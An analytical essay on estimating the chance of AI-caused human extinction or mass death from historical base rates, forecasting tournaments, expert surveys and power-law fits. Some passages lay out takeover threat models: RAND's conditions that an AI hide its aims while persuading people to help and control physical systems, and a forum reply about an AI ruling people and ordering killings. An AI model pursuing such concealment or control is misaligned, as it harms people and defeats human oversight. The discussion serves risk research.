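RAND, an American research organisation, asked what an AI system would need to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear, biological and climate routes.

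They concluded that some people would probably survive even if all the world's nuclear weapons were used. They thought an engineered pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, but it would somehow have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, although secretly producing much stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale might be.

The team thought that in every scenario the system would need to have the goal of causing extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after humans were gone. Vermeer concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. If that is right, accident records are useless for estimating the risk of extinction by AI.

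The requirement for a goal can be challenged. Habitat destruction, which is on Steinhardt's list of causes, has wiped out species without anyone intending it, and AI might do the same to people. The requirement that AI be able to operate without people is harder to dismiss, and it closely matches Steinhardt's condition that the newcomer must not depend on the species it destroys.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that extinction becomes easy once people lose control. An AI system that ruled a population could order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done in genocides, and it would have unlimited time. This is a reasonable objection to treating extinction as a single quick attack. But the argument starts from a system that already rules people, so it leaves open how likely that is and why the system would kill them.

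However detailed they are, none of these scenarios comes with a probability. Sienicki and Sienicki set out a sequence that runs from a hazardous use or failure of AI to real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, global catastrophe, failed recovery and finally a permanent outcome such as extinction. That makes six transitions, and they insist that each one needs its own evidence. Suppose that every transition has the same chance of happening once the previous one has:

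| Chance of each transition | Chance of completing all six |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The same story fits all three rows. Sienicki and Sienicki also give a formula for scoring a pathway by factors such as capability, autonomy and weak safeguards, but say the scores are not calibrated to probabilities. They suggest measuring narrower things instead, such as how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. Such tests could provide numbers for some of the earlier transitions, but recovery from local failures would still be weak evidence about recovery from a global one.

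### Harms that build up slowly

The scenarios above mostly involve one identifiable disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls these "decisive" risks and contrasts them with "accumulative" ones. In her account, harms such as manipulation, misinformation, mass surveillance and cyberattacks gradually weaken political institutions, markets and public trust. None is catastrophic alone, but eventually a modest shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

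A catalogue of death tolls would misrepresent this process. It would list most of the early harms as minor events, or omit them because nobody died, and then attribute the final deaths to the drought, war or epidemic that triggered the collapse. Even if the rate of such shocks never changed, the chance that a shock becomes a disaster would, and this would change the shape of the tail of the distribution.

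By the 1920s, better transport had helped to make droughts in northern China far less deadly. If AI weakened a country's ability to organise famine relief, deaths might rise again. Famine records are therefore a reasonable starting point for forecasting accumulative harms, as long as the forecaster also tracks the strength of the institutions involved.

Historical death tolls are less useful for predicting a collapse that is permanent and worldwide, because countries hit by famine have usually been able to get help from elsewhere. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that an unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how much damage would bring society to the critical point, so her account, like the other scenarios, describes how a catastrophe could happen but not how probable it is.

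Some accumulative harms might not kill anyone. People could hand over so many decisions to AI that they permanently lose influence over their future while remaining healthy and rich. Grey and Segerie's definition of a catastrophe covers harms that affect about 10% of humanity, which could include mass unemployment. Forecasters who use that definition are not estimating the chance that 10% of humanity dies, so they can't get their estimate from the tail of a distribution of death tolls.

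### Matching each harm to a record

In the table, "disputed" marks entries where researchers disagree or the evidence points both ways.

| Harm | Closest record | What carries over | What does not | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | Past wars, with models of nuclear war | Limits set by weapons, supplies and food | The time leaders have to decide, and who advises them | Rate and shape (direction disputed) |
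| Biological attack | Past attacks for the rate, natural epidemics for the spread | Contagion, immunity and isolation, for natural pathogens | The number of capable attackers, and the limits on engineered pathogens | Rate (size disputed), possibly shape |
| Failure in infrastructure or medicine | Industrial accidents and harmful drugs | Physical limits at each site, and withdrawal once someone notices | The independence of separate sites and backups | Scale and shape |
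| Cyberattack | Insurance claims for cyber events | Spread through shared software, and repair | Any link between organisations affected and deaths | Rate (direction disputed) |
| Loss of control | Extinctions of other species (disputed) | The danger from a capable newcomer | Today's AI depends on people, who can test and alter it | No baseline to change |
| Slow accumulation of smaller harms | Famines | Weak institutions make shocks deadlier | Help from unaffected countries, and harms without deaths | Shape (permanent collapse disputed) |

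## Published AI risk estimates that use or reject historical base rates

Some forecasters have calculated a risk from AI by extending a historical pattern. Others have used history as a starting point for their own judgement, and a few think it offers no usable starting point. Their results are hard to compare because they concern different outcomes over different periods. For example, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about disasters that kill at least a million people, far fewer than extinction would. The table also includes an estimate by Michael Dickens, who debated extinction risk with Vasco Grilo online.

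| Source | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2023 | At least 10% of humanity killed | 25 years | Historical base rate plus judgement | 5%, plus 10 points for AI |
| Freitas-Groff | 2023 | Extinction caused by artificial general intelligence | By 2070 | Several reference classes | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 |
| Grilo | About 2024 | Extinction caused by an AI malfunction | By 2100 | Power law through forecasts of small AI disasters | 0.004% |
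| Dickens | About 2024 | Extinction caused by AI | 10 years | Judgement | 6% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills at least 10% within five years; AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Judgement after team discussion | 2.13%; 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 2022 | As above | By 2100 | As above | 12%; 3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 2025 survey | A million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable harm | 5 years | Judgement over three survey rounds | 21.5% for the highest-rated of 24 risks |

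### Steinhardt's ten extra points

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt estimates a 15% chance that some event will kill at least 10% of humanity in the next 25 years. Five percentage points come from his catalogue and fitted line, and he adds the other ten for AI based on personal judgement. Those ten points are about 0.4% a year, so he expects AI alone to cause such events twice as often as wars, famines and epidemics combined have since 1500.

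Steinhardt argues that AI shares several properties with past causes of mass death, such as the ability to copy itself. He adds that humans evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150, while developers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size. AI might also save lives by helping researchers prevent famine, or by making people richer and politics calmer. Steinhardt gives these benefits less weight because many technologies have had them, but almost none could copy themselves, adapt and coordinate.

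These reasons support adding something for AI, but someone who accepted all of them could have added one percentage point or thirty. The historical part of the estimate hardly affects the total. If Steinhardt had used the steeper exponent that fits his catastrophes since 1500, the historical part would have fallen from 5% to about 0.1%, and the total would still have been about 10%.

### What drives 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6

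Freitas-Groff averaged many reference classes to limit personal adjustments. The table shows what four of them imply for the first 50 years of superhuman AI. A fifth, the record of AI incidents, gave about 0.07%.

| Reference class | Weighted average | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats of extinction, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% | 0.056% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 58.5% |
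| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Extinctions after a more capable species appeared | 6.7% | 67% |

The known threats lower the estimate towards 1 in 10,000, and the extinctions of other species raise it towards 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff gives these two classes the most weight, so the overall result depends heavily on how he combines them. An ordinary weighted average of all the classes is about 4%, but a geometric mean, which gives more influence to very small values, is about 0.03%. Grilo's war estimates were sensitive to the same kind of choice.

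The figures for other species also depend on which species are counted alongside humans. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff knows of no other fairly intelligent animals that have caused extinctions, so he also spreads the human figure across the eight species of great ape, which gives 6%, and across 450 species of primate, which gives 0.1%. The 0.1% figure makes sense only if an AI system is equally likely to resemble any of the 450 species, including humans.

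Those extinctions also took thousands of years. To convert them into a 50-year risk, Freitas-Groff considers two possible rates at which AI could change the world. If AI changes the world no faster than a new species does, it will cause almost no extinctions in 50 years. If its effect depends on the number of computations it performs, it could do as much in 50 years as humans have done in their whole history. He gives the two possibilities equal weight, a choice that can't be checked against the fossil record.

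For earlier inventions, he used a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n threatening inventions that did not cause extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

The formula gives about 6% for seven inventions and about 0.6% for 81, which are close to the top and bottom of his range for this class. It starts at 50% with no inventions, which is the main reason a short list of comparable inventions produces a high estimate.

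Freitas-Groff also used reference classes to estimate how much of humanity's resources AI might come to control and got 5 to 60%. Humans have taken over much of the world's land without wiping out most other species, so this method makes a loss of control look far more likely than extinction.

### A power law through forecasts

Grilo's 0.004% comes from a power law he fitted to predictions about small AI disasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. The curve describes what forecasters expect, because AI has caused too few deaths to fit a curve to them.

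Estimates of AI risk depend on how the forecasting questions measure a disaster. In about 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Those probabilities correspond to an average of 1.6 disasters above the lower threshold and 0.29 above the higher one, so the larger disasters are 5.6 times rarer.

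If we take the thresholds as death tolls, events ten times as large are 5.6 times rarer, and the tail exponent is 0.75. Extending that curve to eight billion deaths gives a 0.002% chance of extinction by 2100, close to Grilo's figure. If we take the thresholds as financial losses, events 200 times as large are 5.6 times rarer, and the exponent is 0.32. If each death is valued at $10 million, as in one question on the prediction market Manifold, this curve gives about a 5% chance of extinction by 2100. The two results come from the same two forecasts but differ by a factor of about 2,000. Neither is clearly right, because either kind of harm would satisfy the questions.

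Metaculus forecasters also estimate the risk of extreme disasters directly, and their estimates are much higher than Grilo's. They gave a 33% chance that the world population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if it did, which implies a 13% chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI. They gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the world population below 5,000, about 500 times Grilo's estimate for extinction.

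A malfunction that kills 1,000 people may have little in common with a system that escapes human control, and Grilo's estimate leaves out deliberate misuse. He could reply that people forecast small disasters better than extinction, so it is safer to ask them about small disasters and calculate the risk of extinction from their answers. That would be a good argument if the same process caused both.

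### The exchange between Grilo and Dickens

Dickens gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction and "maybe" a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied the two to get a 6% chance of extinction in that time, and then asked what this implied about smaller disasters. Using an exponent of 1.60 from studies of war deaths, he calculated that an event that kills 10% of humanity has a 2.5% chance of killing everyone. The chance of losing at least 10% would then be

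0.06 / 10^(−1.60) ≈ 2.39

or 239%, which is impossible for a probability. Grilo concluded that Dickens's estimate did not fit the usual pattern of catastrophes.

Dickens liked the model but thought it was wrong for AI. In the scenario he considered most likely, a superintelligent AI kills either everyone or no one. He put the chance that AI would kill about 10% of people in the next ten years at roughly 1 in 1,000. This could happen if, for example, a country gave an AI system control of its nuclear weapons, but he considered it much less likely than extinction.

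Neither of them noticed that 1.60 was the wrong exponent. It is the average density exponent from seven published fits to war deaths that Rani Martin collected. The tail exponent is one less, or 0.60. Braumoeller's odds support this. On his curve, a war is only about 17 times less likely to kill 8 billion people than to kill 30 million, which requires a tail exponent of about 0.5. A tail exponent of 1.60 would make it more than 7,000 times less likely.

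With the correct exponent, the calculation becomes

0.06 / 10^(−0.60) ≈ 0.24

A 24% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity within ten years would be terrifying, but it is a valid probability, so there is no longer a contradiction.

On the corrected curve, disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity but leave survivors account for about 18 of the 24 percentage points. Dickens's figures imply about 0.1 percentage points for the same disasters. He thinks the probability is concentrated at 100% of humanity killed, while Grilo thinks it declines before that point. Data on wars cannot show which distribution AI would produce. Grilo puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years below one in a million.

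Like Greenblatt, Dickens argued that even someone who is 99% sure of the power law should get most of their estimate of extinction risk from other models, if those give much higher answers. Grilo repeated his view that a power law overstates the risk, which is a reason to lower the power law's estimate but not those of the other models. Dickens's claim that AI kills either everyone or no one is weaker, because an AI system that tried to take control and failed could still kill a great many people.

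### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered the questions that Grilo put to Dickens. They forecast individually, then discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 now, they also asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who came closest. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

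Each pair of medians for catastrophe and extinction implies a tail exponent for death tolls between 10% and 100% of humanity. The tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors hardly affects the calculation. The nuclear row uses a range because the organisers reported only that superforecasters considered extinction by nuclear weapons roughly a tenth as likely as extinction by AI.

| Forecast | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe | Implied tail exponent |
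|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI by 2100, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 0.75 |
| AI by 2100, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% | 0.60 |
| Nuclear weapons by 2100, superforecasters | 4% | 0.04–0.08% | 1–2% | 1.7–2.0 |
| AI by 2030, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% | 2.0 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, but far less likely to cause human extinction. Their AI forecasts also had a much heavier tail for later dates, with the exponent falling from 2.0 for 2030 to 0.75 for 2100. They seem to have expected later AI systems to be a different kind of cause from early ones. If so, a curve fitted to the damage from early systems would understate the danger from later ones.

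The experts' exponent for AI equals the average exponent for wars, but this is probably a coincidence, since participants did not report deriving their forecasts from a curve. The exponents are also approximate, because a group's median for extinction divided by its median for catastrophe may not match the ratio that a typical member had in mind.

Participants used base rates informally. One team argued that killing even 10% of people would be so difficult that the base rate made it very unlikely. Another pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples alone number about 10,000, twice the threshold for extinction. Sceptics also cited failed predictions of human-level AI. More worried participants extrapolated instead from the growth in computing power over the previous 78 years.

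The answers may also reflect how the organisers asked the questions. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, which may have drawn people towards similar figures. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question format changed. Who took part may matter too, since 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

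### Why the two groups disagreed

Months of discussion changed few minds. One obvious explanation is that superforecasters expected powerful AI to arrive later, and a survey after the tournament partly tested this. It asked for the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure had been about nine times as high and was now six times as high, so most of the gap remained even when both groups assumed the same arrival date. (The experts' figures come from fewer than 25 people.)

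The later adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters also ended with their estimates far apart, at 0.12% and 20% respectively. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the collaboration's organisers traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in early 2023, probably cost about $60 million to train, though outside estimates are uncertain. In another forecasting competition in 2022, participants underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the one most closely related to safety.

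These results are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' slow timelines. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can misjudge the price of a training run and still be right about whether AI will kill people. Forecasts of slow progress also tend to be proven wrong sooner, since a prediction that little will happen by 2024 can fail in 2023, while a prediction of disaster by 2100 can't fail until 2100. The superforecasters' answers to the later survey suggest that correcting only their timelines would raise their extinction estimate to about 1%, still well below the experts'.

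The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction, with a median of 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters. The organisers thought this might be a sign that the lower estimates were more accurate, but familiarity could explain the result, because superforecasters outscored experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

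### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk for the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

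| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm if current practices continue | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if current practices continued. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance that one or more of the 18 would cause a catastrophe by 2030. They did not ask for the joint probability, and the catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

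These percentages look far higher than the tournament's, but their threshold is one million deaths, while the tournament's was 800 million. With a tail exponent of 0.6, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths corresponds to a 0.4% chance of 800 million. Saeri and colleagues quote a range of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030 from earlier forecasting studies, so much of the apparent disagreement could come from the different thresholds.

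This conversion probably overstates the risk of mass death implied by the Delphi figures, because a catastrophe in the study need not kill anyone. A financial loss of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy also qualifies. If each death is valued at $10 million, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during testing because some AI risks already cause more damage than that in a year.

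Manifold traders gave a 32% chance of AI crossing either of the same two thresholds, a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, before 2030. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, because traders on some of Manifold's smaller markets gave a higher chance of at least 10,000 deaths than of at least 1,000, which is impossible.

The experts in the Delphi study specialize in AI risk, and some volunteered, so they may be more worried than other researchers. Each rated only the risks in their own field. They disagreed most about subjects with no historical base rate, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The survey therefore shows what these specialists fear but cannot replace the missing historical data.

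### The case against giving a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard all probability estimates of existential risk from AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability with a reference class, a reliable model or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these exists for extinction by AI. They consider the models no better than the proposed reference classes. For example, some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this depends on shaky assumptions and does not address loss of control.

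Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasters' track records almost useless for judging forecasts of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

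The numbers are so large because only about one event in 100 in this example is rare enough to reveal the difference. Testing forecasters only on rare events could expose a bad one much sooner. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and those forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. Exaggerated forecasts of rare events are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their more basic objection still holds, because a good record on 300 other rare events would not show that someone could forecast extinction by AI.

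They also argue that scoring rules encourage inflated estimates, because a forecaster who cannot decide between 1% and 0.01% does best on average by reporting about 0.5%, which is close to the higher figure. But if both figures are equally plausible, 0.5% is the correct probability. Greenblatt preferred the mean of Grilo's war estimates to the median for the same reason.

Refusing to give a number does not remove the need for a decision. Suppose that a safety measure would cost $100 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, the measure is worth its cost when the risk is above

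$100 billion / (0.1 × $80 quadrillion) = 1/80,000

A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as though the risk is too low to justify the cost, whether or not it publishes an estimate. Even Grilo's estimate of 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, would be high enough to justify the measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider it dangerous to justify policies by multiplying the probability of catastrophe by its stakes, because when the stakes are so large, almost any invented probability can justify drastic action. An assumption that a policy would cut the risk by a tenth is also a guess. They add that a democratic government must be able to explain restrictions to the people they burden, and that citing a forecaster's 1% estimate is not enough. They instead favor policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

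One reader replied that governments should also check whether their policies would be adequate if the risk were high. The same reader noted that Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. That is a claim about how likely extinction is under different policies, so it needs the kind of evidence they say nobody has.
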